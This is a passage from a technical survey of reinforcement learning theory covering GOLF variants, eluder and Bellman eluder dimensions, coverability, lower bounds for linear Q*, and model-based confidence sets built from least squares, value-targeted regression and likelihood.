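The squared loss treats an error of a given size the same wherever it occurs. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) show in *Eluder dimension* that this is wasteful when the best policy has a cost close to zero. Their algorithm $\ell$-GOLF minimises costs that add up to at most 1 per episode, and it replaces GOLF's squared loss with a general loss $\ell$. Under the log loss, a candidate that predicts 0.51 when the true cost is 0.6 has an expected excess loss of about 0.016 per visit, while one that predicts 0.01 when the true cost is 0.1 has an excess of about 0.145. Both candidates underestimate the cost by 0.09, so the excess squared loss is 0.0081 in both cases.

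Bakhtiari and colleagues require the excess loss to be bounded, with a variance at most proportional to its mean, much as in the GOLF proof. They also require the expected excess loss to be at least a constant times $(p-q)^2/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the prediction and $q$ is the true mean. The squared loss fails this last requirement when $p$ and $q$ are both small.

Under these conditions, and again assuming realizability and completeness, the leading term of the regret is like GOLF's but multiplied by $\sqrt{v^\star}$, where $v^\star$ is the expected cost of the best policy. This term also uses a localised version of the eluder dimension. For $v^\star=0.01$ the extra factor is one tenth. The remaining terms do not shrink with $v^\star$ and can be large. In the one-step logistic model they include a multiple of $e^S$, where $S$ bounds the norm of the parameters, so the improvement may appear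 only after many episodes. The new loss reduces the number of episodes needed, but the computational problem remains because the algorithm still searches a confidence set for its most optimistic member.

Other work changes the objective. A policy trained in one environment may fail in another that behaves slightly differently, so robust reinforcement learning judges a policy by its worst-case return over all transition probabilities within a distance $\sigma$ of those in the training environment. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) adapts GOLF to this objective. The targets now require the worst-case expected value of the next state, although the agent's data come only from the training environment.

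Computing that worst case directly would require solving a separate optimisation problem for every state and action. Ghosh and colleagues rewrite it as an expectation under the training environment, with two extra numbers for each state and action. They choose both numbers using functions from a second class, and fit those functions to all the data in one minimisation. The algorithm then builds its confidence set from squared errors and picks the most optimistic candidate, as GOLF does.

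When each step's reward is at most 1, the robust regret is of order $HB\sqrt{dK}$, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the approximation error of the second class. Here $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension for worst-case backups, and $B$ depends on $\sigma$ and the distance measure. The result assumes that completeness also holds for worst-case backups, and that the worst case involves only transitions that can occur in the training environment. Without the second assumption, the number of episodes needed can be exponential. The single fit replaces the separate problems for each state and action, but the algorithm must still search for the most optimistic candidate.

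## Complexity measures that turn small past errors into small regret

We have not yet proved the counting lemma in GOLF's regret proof, which limits how often a candidate can fit all the past data and still be badly wrong under its own policy. The limit depends on the problem's complexity, for which theorists have proposed several measures. These measures all bound the number of episodes but not the running time.

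A small $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ does not guarantee small regret. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, an agent repeatedly chooses among $A$ actions, and the class has one candidate reward function per action. Candidate $i$ assigns a reward of 1 to action $i$ and 1/2 to every other action. With 1,000 actions, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is about 7. But each failed action rules out only one candidate, so even without noise the agent needs about 500 tries on average to find the best action.

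### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure how far observations at some points determine a function at others. Take a class $\mathcal{G}$ and points $x_1,\dots,x_n$. A further point $z$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of them if two functions $g,g'\in\mathcal{G}$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(x_i)-g'(x_i)\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad g(z)-g'(z)>\varepsilon.$$

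The two functions nearly agree on everything observed so far, so the past data can still leave the value at $z$ uncertain. The eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is $\varepsilon'$-independent of the points before it, for some fixed $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$. In the example with 1,000 actions, this dimension is 999 for small $\varepsilon$, because candidates $t$ and $t+1$ agree on actions 1 to $t-1$ and differ on action $t$.

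Linear functions do much better. Let $g(x)=\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ and $x$ have $d$ entries and norm at most 1. The difference $w$ of two parameter vectors has norm at most 2. Write $V=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top+\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{4}I$. If $z$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of the earlier points, some $w$ has $\sum_i(w^\top x_i)^2\le\varepsilon^2$ and $w^\top z>\varepsilon$. Then $w^\top Vw\le2\varepsilon^2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

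$$\varepsilon<w^\top z\le\sqrt{w^\top Vw}\,\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}\le\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}.$$

So $z^\top V^{-1}z>1/2$. Adding $z$ to the data multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1+z^\top V^{-1}z$, which is more than 3/2. The determinant starts at $(\varepsilon^2/4)^d$, and after $n$ points it is at most $(\varepsilon^2/4+n/d)^d$. A sequence of $n$ surprises therefore satisfies

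$$n\le\frac{d}{\log(3/2)}\,\log\Big(1+\frac{4n}{d\varepsilon^2}\Big),$$

which makes $n$ at most of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ there can be at most 224 surprises, and for $\varepsilon=0.001$ at most 469, regardless of the number of possible points. There are only $d$ separate directions to learn. The logarithm appears because a short vector $x$ tests its direction only weakly, so a longer vector in the same direction can surprise the agent again.

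For single-step problems, Foster and Rakhlin show that an optimistic algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{d_E K\log|\mathcal{F}|}$, where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension at scale $1/\sqrt{K}$. The same approach covers generalised linear functions, which apply a fixed increasing curve to $\theta^\top x$. If the slope of the curve stays between $\mu$ and $L$, the eluder dimension is at most order $(L/\mu)^2$ times its value in the linear case.

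### The Bellman eluder dimension and the counting lemma

In an MDP the agent chooses a policy, and the environment then draws the states. Jin and colleagues therefore replace points by distributions, and differences between functions by Bellman errors. Let $\Phi$ be a class of functions. A distribution $\nu$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ if some $\phi\in\Phi$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}[\phi]\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad\big|\mathbb{E}_\nu[\phi]\big|>\varepsilon.$$

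The distributional eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence, defined as before. The Bellman eluder dimension is the largest value, over the steps $h$, of this dimension for the Bellman errors $f_h-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}$ of all candidates. The distributions can be either those that the candidates' greedy policies generate or those that put all their mass on a single state and action. GOLF's regret bound holds with whichever choice gives the smaller dimension.

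If the class is complete, $\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}_h$, so every Bellman error is a difference between two members of $\mathcal{F}_h$. When defined over single-point distributions, the Bellman eluder dimension is therefore at most the largest eluder dimension of the classes $\mathcal{F}_h$.

For the counting lemma, fix a step $h$. Let $\phi_k$ be the Bellman error of the candidate that GOLF picks in episode $k$, and let $\mu_k$ be the distribution of states and actions under that candidate's policy. Suppose that in every episode

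$$\sum_{t=1}^{k-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}[\phi_k]\big)^2\le\beta.$$

Then at most $(\beta/\varepsilon^2+1)\,d$ episodes have $|\mathbb{E}_{\mu_k}[\phi_k]|>\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the distributional eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$. GOLF meets the condition, up to a constant factor in $\beta$, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

The sum evaluates the current function $\phi_k$ on the earlier distributions. The main text of Jin and colleagues' paper has $\phi_i$ instead of $\phi_k$, but the appendix has the correct index. The misprinted condition would directly limit the errors that the lemma is meant to control, so Cauchy–Schwarz would bound their sum without any notion of dimension.

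To prove the lemma, we call an episode bad if its error exceeds $\varepsilon$, and sort the distributions of the bad episodes into $L$ bins, where $L$ is the smallest whole number greater than $\beta/\varepsilon^2$. Each new distribution goes into a bin whose contents it is $\varepsilon$-independent of. By the definition of the dimension, no bin can hold more than $d$ distributions. If there were more than $Ld$ bad episodes, some distribution $\mu_k$ would fit into none of the bins. Since $\phi_k$ has an error above $\varepsilon$ under $\mu_k$, its squared errors on the contents of each bin would sum to more than $\varepsilon^2$. Over all bins they would sum to more than $L\varepsilon^2>\beta$, which contradicts the condition. So there are at most $Ld\le(\beta/\varepsilon^2+1)\,d$ bad episodes.

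With $d=20$ and $\beta=33$, for example, at most 66,020 episodes can have an error above 0.1 at a given step, however long the agent runs. To bound the total error, sort the errors from largest to smallest. The lemma implies that the $t$-th largest is at most $\sqrt{d\beta/(t-d)}$ for $t>d$, as long as it exceeds $1/\sqrt{K}$. Adding these up gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu_k}[\phi_k]\big|\le d+2\sqrt{d\beta K}+\sqrt{K},$$

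with $d$ now taken at scale $1/\sqrt{K}$. Summing over the $H$ steps completes the proof of GOLF's regret bound.

### Bellman rank and bilinear classes

The Bellman rank from the analysis of OLIVE leads to the same kind of bound. If the rank is $M$, the average error of candidate $f$ under policy $\pi$ is the inner product of two $M$-dimensional vectors, one depending on $\pi$ and the other on $f$. The determinant argument for linear functions then applies to the policy vectors, so the Bellman eluder dimension is at most of order $M\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

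Foster and Rakhlin show that the rank is at most $SA$ for tabular MDPs, at most $d$ for linear MDPs with linear candidates, and at most $d^2+1$ for control problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and $d$-dimensional states and actions. In the original definition by Jiang and colleagues, the action at the tested step comes from the candidate under test. Under that definition, the rank of a block MDP is at most its number of hidden states, even if the candidates are neural networks.

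In an example from Jin and colleagues, the Bellman eluder dimension stays small while both older measures grow with the number of actions. There is one decision with $m$ actions, all with reward 0, and candidate $i$ predicts 2 for action $i$ and 1 for every other action. The matrix of average errors has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so its rank is $m$. The eluder dimension is at least $m-1$, because candidates $t$ and $t+1$ differ on action $t$ but agree on all earlier ones. The Bellman eluder dimension is at most 5 for every $m$, because every candidate is wrong by at least 1 on every action, so a few plays of any actions refute them all. The eluder dimension is larger because it measures how long two candidates can remain hard to tell apart, rather than how long a candidate can remain consistent with the data.

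Du and colleagues introduced bilinear classes in 2021, at the same time as the Bellman eluder dimension. They keep the inner product but allow other losses in place of the average Bellman error, so their framework also covers methods that learn a model of the transitions. They measure the vectors by their effective dimension, which is a stricter requirement because a small effective dimension implies a small eluder dimension. Jin and colleagues conclude that neither framework contains the other. Bilinear classes include problems of low witness rank, a counterpart of Bellman rank for model classes, which the Bellman eluder dimension does not handle. However, they do not include every complete class of low eluder dimension, and the Bellman eluder dimension handles all of these. For generalised linear functions with $d$ features, the Bellman eluder dimension is about $d$, while the effective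 dimension is at least of order $d^2$.

### Coverability

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, start from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn from a fixed dataset. Offline guarantees typically require the data to cover every state and action that some policy could reach. The coverability coefficient asks how good the coverage of the best possible dataset would be:

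$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\inf_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\;\sup_{\pi,h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

Here $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ visits $(s,a)$ at step $h$, and $\pi$ ranges over the greedy policies of the candidates. The online agent never sees a sample from the best $\mu$ and does not need to know it.

Xie and colleagues show that the coefficient equals the largest value over $h$ of $\sum_{s,a}\sup_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a)$. Taking $\mu_h$ proportional to $\sup_\pi d_h^\pi$ makes every ratio at most the sum, so the coefficient is no larger than the sum. Conversely, if all ratios are at most $C$, then $\sup_\pi d_h^\pi\le C\mu_h$, and summing over states and actions shows that the sum is at most $C$. For example, suppose the agent in a block MDP sees a random picture of one of five hidden states and has two actions. The chance of seeing a given picture is at most the highest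 chance of reaching its hidden state times the chance that this state produces the picture. Summed over all pictures and both actions, this is at most 10, even with $10^{30}$ possible pictures.

With a complete class and total reward at most 1, Xie and colleagues prove that GOLF, without any change to the algorithm, has regret of order

$$H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,K\log(KH|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)\,\log K}.$$

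Their proof treats the early visits to each state and action separately. A pair $(s,a)$ is in its burn-in phase until the expected number of past visits, $D_k(s,a)=\sum_{i<k}d_h^{\pi^i}(s,a)$, reaches $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\mu_h(s,a)$. Since $\mu_h$ sums to 1, the burn-in phases of all pairs together contribute at most $2C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ to the total error at step $h$. For the remaining visits, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the total error by

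$$\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^k}(s,a)^2}{D_k(s,a)}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_{s,a}D_k(s,a)\,\phi_k(s,a)^2}.$$

The second factor is of order $\sqrt{K\beta}$ because GOLF keeps squared errors on past data small. In the first factor, the sum of $d_h^{\pi^k}/D_k$ over $k$ grows like $\log K$ for each pair, much as $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ does. The remaining factors $\sup_\pi d_h^\pi$, summed over pairs, are at most $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$.

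The argument relies on squared errors, which cannot cancel between states, so it does not extend to algorithms such as OLIVE that use average errors. Xie and colleagues leave open whether coverability and realizability suffice without completeness. They also show that some weaker forms of coverage, such as a dataset that covers only the states and actions of a single good policy, are enough offline but not online.

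Coverability can stay small despite irrelevant noise that makes the older measures large. Suppose a robot's camera also films a television. The picture changes over time and affects what the robot sees, but the robot's actions don't influence it. In an exogenous block MDP, the hidden state likewise has one part that the agent can influence and another that evolves on its own. The coverability coefficient is at most the number of states of the first part times the number of actions, while the Bellman rank and the Bellman eluder dimension can be arbitrarily large. The regret guarantee here also requires a complete function class. Xie and colleagues call it a "luckiness" guarantee because it is unclear how to construct such a class for every exogenous block MDP.

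Conversely, the Bellman rank can be small when the coverability coefficient is large. Suppose there is one state and a million actions, each with a different feature vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, and rewards are linear in the features. Every action is the best one for some candidate value function, so the coverability coefficient is a million, but the Bellman rank is at most 10, the dimension of the features.

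### The sequential extrapolation coefficient

Xie and colleagues proposed the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC) to cover both cases. For total reward at most 1, it is

$$\mathrm{SEC}=\max_h\,\sup\,\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}[\phi_k]\big)^2}{\max\big\{1,\;\sum_{i<k}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^i}[\phi_k^2]\big\}},$$

where the supremum is over all sequences of candidates and policies, and $\phi_k$ is the Bellman error of the $k$-th candidate at step $h$. Each term compares the squared error in the new episode with the errors of the same candidate on past data. GOLF keeps every denominator below $1+C\beta$ for some constant $C$, so Cauchy–Schwarz immediately gives

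$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}[\phi_k]\big|\le\sqrt{K\,(1+C\beta)\,\mathrm{SEC}}.$$

Tan, Fan and Wei's *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) notes that the SEC is at most of order $d\log K$, where $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension. In some MDPs, $d$ is of order $\sqrt{K}$ but the SEC is constant. GOLF's original regret bound then grows like $K^{3/4}$, while the SEC-based bound for the same algorithm grows like $\sqrt{K}$.

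The generalized eluder coefficient of Zhong and colleagues takes this approach further by using the desired inequality itself as the definition. Up to lower-order terms, it is the smallest $d$ for which the total gap between predicted and actual returns is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the square root of the total loss on past data. Since the loss need not be the Bellman error, this definition covers both bilinear classes and problems of low Bellman eluder dimension. But one must still prove that $d$ is small for each family of problems, usually with one of the arguments above.

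### Neural networks and the localised eluder dimension

The eluder dimension is already exponential for a single artificial neuron. A ReLU neuron computes $\max(\theta^\top x,0)$, and Dong, Yang and Ma in 2021 and Li and colleagues in 2022 proved exponential lower bounds for such functions. To see why, take unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_N$ whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/2, and consider the neurons

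$$g_i(x)=\max\big(u_i^\top x-\tfrac12,\,0\big),$$

where the offset 1/2 is the weight on a constant feature. Neuron $i$ has value 1/2 at $u_i$ and 0 at every other $u_j$. It agrees with the zero function on $u_1,\dots,u_{i-1}$ and differs from it on $u_i$, so the eluder dimension is at least $N$. In 100 dimensions, more than three million such vectors exist, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. Any larger network that can reproduce these neurons has an eluder dimension at least as large.

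How hard the problem is depends on which inputs the agent can choose. If the inputs are the unit vectors and the offset is fixed, the reward is zero for every input more than 60 degrees from $u_i$, and any algorithm needs exponentially many tries. If the agent can also vary the constant feature, it can test each coordinate direction and its opposite. One input of each pair activates the neuron and reveals a weight, so without noise $2d$ tries are enough. The eluder dimension is exponential in both cases. Foster and Rakhlin likewise note that a better bound for the single neuron is possible but requires a different algorithm.

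Another of their examples shows that optimism can be the obstacle. There are 1,024 ordinary actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and ten more with rewards of 0 or −1. The rewards of these ten encode the number of the best ordinary action in binary. An agent can try each of the ten a few times, work out the best action and then play it forever. An optimistic algorithm never tries them because no candidate predicts a positive reward for them, so it has to search through the ordinary actions.

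Guarantees based on the eluder dimension are therefore usually vacuous for neural networks. Bellman rank and coverability are more useful because the environment can make them small whatever the function class. In a block MDP with few hidden states, for example, GOLF's coverability bound holds for neural networks as long as the class is complete.

Bakhtiari and colleagues found a related problem for logistic functions $1/(1+e^{-\theta^\top x})$ when $\theta$ can have norm up to $S$. They measure errors by the expected excess loss and prove that the eluder dimension can be at least

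$$\frac{d-1}{4b}\,e^{\,b/4300},\qquad b=\min\{\lfloor S\rfloor,\,d-1\}.$$

The constant makes this bound weak for moderate $S$, because the exponential factor is at most 1.02 at $S=100$. But the bound still rules out any upper bound that is polynomial in both $S$ and $d$. The regret bound for $\ell$-GOLF is meant to shrink when the best policy has a small cost. In a logistic model the smallest cost can be about $e^{-S}$, and an eluder dimension that is exponential in $S$ can cancel that reduction in regret.

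Their remedy, the localised eluder dimension, counts only surprises from candidates close to the truth. A point is a surprise at scale $\omega$ if some candidate's excess losses add up to at most $\omega$ on the earlier points but exceed $\omega$ on the new one. The localised dimension considers only scales between $\varepsilon$ and a cutoff $\sigma$, while the usual definition has no upper limit. For logistic functions and a cutoff of order $e^{-S}$, the localised dimension is at most of order $d\log(1+S^2/\varepsilon)$, because the slope of the curve changes little among candidates that fit so well. Surprises above the cutoff still add to the regret, but their number does not grow like $\sqrt{K}$. They account for the multiple of $e^S$ in the remaining terms of the bound.

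### Lower bounds when only the optimal Q-function is linear

All these guarantees assume some structure beyond realizability, and lower bounds show that some such assumption is necessary. Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between left and right, every sequence of choices leads to a different final state, and only one final state gives a reward. A class with one model for each possible location of the reward contains the true model. The logarithm of its size is about 14, but the agent has to try more than half a million sequences on average to find the reward. Foster and Rakhlin give the general form of this result. When the total reward per episode is at most 1, there are classes of $S$ models with $S$ states and two actions for which every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{\min\{S,2^H\}K}$, until this exceeds the trivial bound $K$.

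This problem persists when $Q^\star$ is linear, even though $d$ numbers then determine it everywhere. Weisz and colleagues proved this in 2021, even for an agent with a simulator it can query at any state. Wang, Wang and Kakade gave a simpler construction the same year and showed that online learning remains hard even if the best action is better than all others by a constant margin. In both cases the number of samples required is exponential in the smaller of $d$ and $H$, up to constants in the exponent.

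A construction in the style of Wang, Wang and Kakade uses a very large set of actions, each with a unit vector $v(a)$, such that all pairwise inner products are between −1/4 and 1/4. In dimension $d=1000$, about six million such vectors exist. One action $a^\star$ is special, but the agent doesn't know which one. Each state is named after an action, which is unavailable in that state. In state $a$, the agent picks an action $b$, and we write $p=v(a)^\top v(b)+\tfrac12$, which is between 1/4 and 3/4.

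- If $b$ is an ordinary action, the reward is $-p/2$. The agent moves to state $b$ with probability $p$, and otherwise the episode ends.
- If $b=a^\star$, the reward is $p$ and the episode ends.
- At the last step, the reward is $p\,v(b)^\top v(a^\star)$ for every action.

The best choice is always $a^\star$, so the optimal value of state $b$ is $v(b)^\top v(a^\star)+\tfrac12$. For an ordinary action, this gives

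$$Q^\star(a,b)=-\frac p2+p\Big(v(b)^\top v(a^\star)+\frac12\Big)=p\,v(b)^\top v(a^\star).$$

The same formula holds for $a^\star$ and at the last step, so $Q^\star$ is linear in the known features $p\,v(b)$, with the unknown parameter $v(a^\star)$. But before the last step, the agent learns nothing about $a^\star$ from ordinary actions, because neither their rewards nor their transitions depend on it. To find $a^\star$, the agent must either guess it among six million actions or reach the last step, which happens with probability at most $(3/4)^{H-1}$. For $H=50$, this probability is less than one in a million per episode.

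Completeness fails in this construction because the Bellman backup of the zero function is the reward, and before the last step no linear function of the features equals $-p/2$ for millions of ordinary actions and $p$ for the special one. Assuming linear Bellman completeness therefore excludes the example, and ELEANOR's regret bound holds under that assumption. Linear MDPs satisfy it automatically, because the backup of any function is linear. A third assumption, which does not require completeness, is that $V^\star$, like $Q^\star$, is linear in known features, with $d$ features for each function. The learner can then restrict the class to candidates whose maximum over actions is linear in the second set of features at every state. Foster and Rakhlin bound the Bellman rank of this class by $2d$, so a learner can find a near-optimal policy in polynomially many episodes.

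## Model-based methods: confidence sets over transition models

GOLF and its relatives choose among candidate value functions. A model-based method chooses among candidate models of the environment, each of which gives a distribution over next states for every state and action. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the class of models, $M^\star$ for the true one, and $V_M^\pi$ for the return that model $M$ predicts for policy $\pi$. We assume for simplicity that the agent knows the rewards. In episode $k$, an optimistic agent keeps the set $\mathcal{B}^{k-1}$ of models that fit the data so far, and solves

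$$(M^k,\pi^k)\in\arg\max_{M\in\mathcal{B}^{k-1},\;\pi}V_M^{\pi}(s_1).$$

This step is optimistic planning. As with GOLF, if the set contains the truth, the regret of the episode is at most the predicted return of $\pi^k$ minus its actual return. For models, that difference is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}\Big[\big\langle M^k(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)-M^\star(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h),\,V^k_{h+1}\big\rangle\Big],$$

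where $V^k$ is the value function of $\pi^k$ in the model $M^k$, and $\langle m,V\rangle$ is the mean of $V$ when the next state has distribution $m$. The confidence sets below differ in how they keep this sum small.

### Realizability without completeness

GOLF needs completeness because each candidate value function produces its own regression targets, and the class must contain their mean. A model is instead fit to the observed next states, which are the same for every candidate. The correct answer to this estimation problem is $M^\star$, so realizability, which means that the class contains $M^\star$, is enough.

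But realizability is a stronger assumption for models than for value functions. A table of transition probabilities has $S^2A$ entries, while a table of Q-values has $SA$. For the robot whose camera also films a television, a realizable model class has to describe what is on the screen, even if the screen has no effect on the reward.

### Least-squares sets

The most direct approach is to fit the next state itself. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, represent states as vectors and write the next state as a mean $m(s,a)$ plus noise of scale $\sigma$. Least squares gives an estimate $\hat m$, and the confidence set is

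$$\Big\{m:\;\sum_{i}\big\|m(s_i,a_i)-\hat m(s_i,a_i)\big\|_2^2\le\beta\Big\},\qquad\beta\approx8\sigma^2\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta),$$

where the sum runs over all past steps and $\mathcal{N}$ is a covering number of the class of mean functions. The true function stays in the set at all times with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

An error in the predicted state matters only through its effect on value. Osband and Van Roy therefore assume that moving the mean of the next state by a distance $x$ changes the expected future value by at most $Lx$. The part of the regret that comes from unknown transitions is then of order

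$$L\sigma\sqrt{d_Kd_E\,KH},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_E$ is the eluder dimension of the class, $d_K$ measures how fast its log covering number grows at finer scales, and the reward scale enters through $L$. This constant can be large. If we represent $S$ discrete states by $S$ unit vectors, $L$ can be of order $\sqrt{S}$ times the largest value.

Their theorem bounds the regret of posterior sampling, averaged over a prior. Posterior sampling draws a model at random instead of taking the most optimistic one. They also outline an optimistic version with a similar bound that holds with high probability, but they call it computationally intractable even for an agent that can plan in any single model.

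### Value-targeted regression

The sum that bounds the regret involves the model's error only through one number per step, the mean of $V^k_{h+1}$. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, fit that number directly. Their algorithm, UCRL-VTR, stores the value function $V^i$ that it computed at the start of each episode $i$, and fits a model $\hat M$ by minimising

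$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\big\langle M(\cdot\mid s_h^i,a_h^i),V_{h+1}^i\big\rangle-V_{h+1}^i(s_{h+1}^i)\Big)^2.$$

The confidence set contains the models whose value predictions are close to those of $\hat M$:

$$\mathcal{B}^k=\Big\{M\in\mathcal{M}:\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big\langle M(\cdot\mid s_h^i,a_h^i)-\hat M(\cdot\mid s_h^i,a_h^i),\,V_{h+1}^i\big\rangle^2\le\beta\Big\}.$$

All models share the same targets, unlike GOLF's candidates, so the variance from the random next state is the same for every model and does not affect the comparison.

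Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7, a television in the room shows the weather with probability 0.5, and the reward depends only on the door. A model that assigns probability 0.7 to the door opening and 0.9 to the television showing the weather is wrong about the television. UCRL-VTR never rejects this model and doesn't need to, because the model's value predictions are the same as the true model's.

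The early targets come from poor value functions, so one might worry that the algorithm gets stuck. The analysis avoids this problem by treating the value function as part of the input. It applies the eluder dimension to the functions $(s,a,V)\mapsto\langle M(\cdot\mid s,a),V\rangle$, where $V$ ranges over the optimal value functions of the candidate models. If $d$ is this dimension and $\mathcal{N}$ the covering number of these functions, the regret is of order

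$$\sqrt{dH^3K\log\mathcal{N}}$$

when each step's reward is at most 1 and the transitions are the same at every step. Models that differ only in the television count as one function here, so they don't increase the bound.

In a linear mixture model, the transition distribution is a weighted sum of $d$ known distributions with unknown weights. Ayoub and colleagues show that the regret is then at most of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, up to logarithmic factors. (The bound in their abstract, $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ with $T=KH$, is larger than the one in the paper's corollary by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.) They also prove a lower bound of order $H\sqrt{dK}$. The upper bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$, or about 14 for $d=10$ and $H=20$.

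Ayoub and colleagues tested the method on RiverSwim, a chain of three to five states where a current pushes the agent away from the large reward. Models fitted to value targets had lower regret than models fitted to next-state frequencies when combined with optimism, but did worse with $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. These tabular problems were small enough for exact computation, but Ayoub and colleagues describe optimistic planning as intractable for general model classes.

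### Likelihood sets and Hellinger distance

A third option is to keep the models under which the observed data are nearly as probable as under the best model. Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic MLE*, analyse the set

$$\mathcal{B}^k=\Big\{M\in\mathcal{B}^{k-1}:\;\sum_{i}\log M^{\pi^i}(\tau^i)\ge\max_{M'\in\mathcal{M}}\sum_{i}\log M'^{\,\pi^i}(\tau^i)-\beta\Big\},$$

where $\tau^i$ is the sequence of states and actions in episode $i$ and $M^\pi$ is the distribution of such sequences under policy $\pi$. In an MDP, the probabilities of the agent's own actions cancel, so this amounts to comparing the log-probabilities of the observed transitions.

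A bound on the likelihood gives a bound on the squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{hel}^2(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2=1-\sum_x\sqrt{p(x)q(x)}.$$

To see why, fix a model $M$. For the $i$-th observed transition, let $\rho_i$ be the probability of the next state under $M$ divided by its probability under $M^\star$, and let $u_i$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the two predictions. Since the environment draws the next state from $M^\star$,

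$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\rho_i}\big]=\sum_{s'}\sqrt{M(s'\mid s_i,a_i)\,M^\star(s'\mid s_i,a_i)}=1-u_i\le e^{-u_i}.$$

The product of $\sqrt{\rho_i}\,e^{u_i}$ over all transitions therefore has mean at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $|\mathcal{M}|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal{M}|$. Taking logarithms and a union bound over the models, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model satisfies

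$$\sum_iu_i\le\frac12\sum_i\log\frac1{\rho_i}+\log\frac{|\mathcal{M}|}{\delta}.$$

For a model in the confidence set, $\sum_i\log(1/\rho_i)$ is at most $\beta$, because the model's log-likelihood is within $\beta$ of the maximum and that of $M^\star$ cannot exceed the maximum. The squared distances therefore sum to at most $\beta/2+\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$. The ratio $\rho_i$ has mean at most 1, so the same argument shows that $\beta=\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$ is enough to keep $M^\star$ in the set. To cover all $K$ episodes, we replace $\delta$ by $\delta/K$.

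Liu and colleagues instead bound the squared total variation distance, which is at most twice the squared Hellinger distance. For infinite classes, they replace $|\mathcal{M}|$ with a bracketing number, which is similar to a covering number but somewhat larger.

They need one more condition, which plays the role of the counting lemma: models that predict well under past policies must not keep failing under new ones. It holds for problems of low witness rank, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2019 as the counterpart of Bellman rank for models. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, every model $M$ has vectors $f_h(M)$ and $g_h(M)$ in $d$ dimensions such that, for all pairs of models,

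$$\frac1\kappa\big|\langle f_h(M),g_h(M')\rangle\big|\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_M}\Big[\big\|M'(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)-M^\star(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)\big\|_1\Big]\le\big|\langle f_h(M),g_h(M')\rangle\big|.$$

The agent plays $\pi_M$, the optimal policy of $M$, in the true environment. If each step's reward is at most 1, the regret is then of order $\kappa\sqrt{dK\log\mathcal{N}}$ times a polynomial in $H$. For example, consider a machine with 20 on-off components and two actions, where the next state of each component depends on the action and three known components. It has about a million states, but $d=2\times20\times2^3=320$ and $\kappa=20$.

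The same algorithm also works in some environments where the agent sees only part of the state, though the agent may have to supplement $\pi^k$ with exploratory actions. When it does, the theorem of Liu and colleagues bounds the shortfall of the policies $\pi^k$, not the regret of the policies the agent plays.

### Second-order bounds and nearly deterministic environments

Likelihood is especially effective at ruling out wrong models when the environment has little randomness. Suppose a robot never slips, and a candidate model gives it a slip probability of 0.01. Each step without a slip lowers the candidate's log-likelihood by $-\log0.99\approx0.01005$ relative to the true model's. With a million models and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is about 16.8, and the candidate leaves the set after 1,673 steps. If slipping changes the value by 1, the candidate's squared error is only 0.0001 per step, so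 a least-squares set with the same $\beta$ would keep it for about 168,000 steps.

In general, a model with a false slip probability of $\epsilon$ stays in the confidence set for about $\beta/\epsilon$ steps and adds at most $\epsilon$ to the regret at each one, for a total of at most about $\beta$. Under least squares the total is about $\beta/\epsilon$, which is why GOLF's regret scales as $\sqrt K$.

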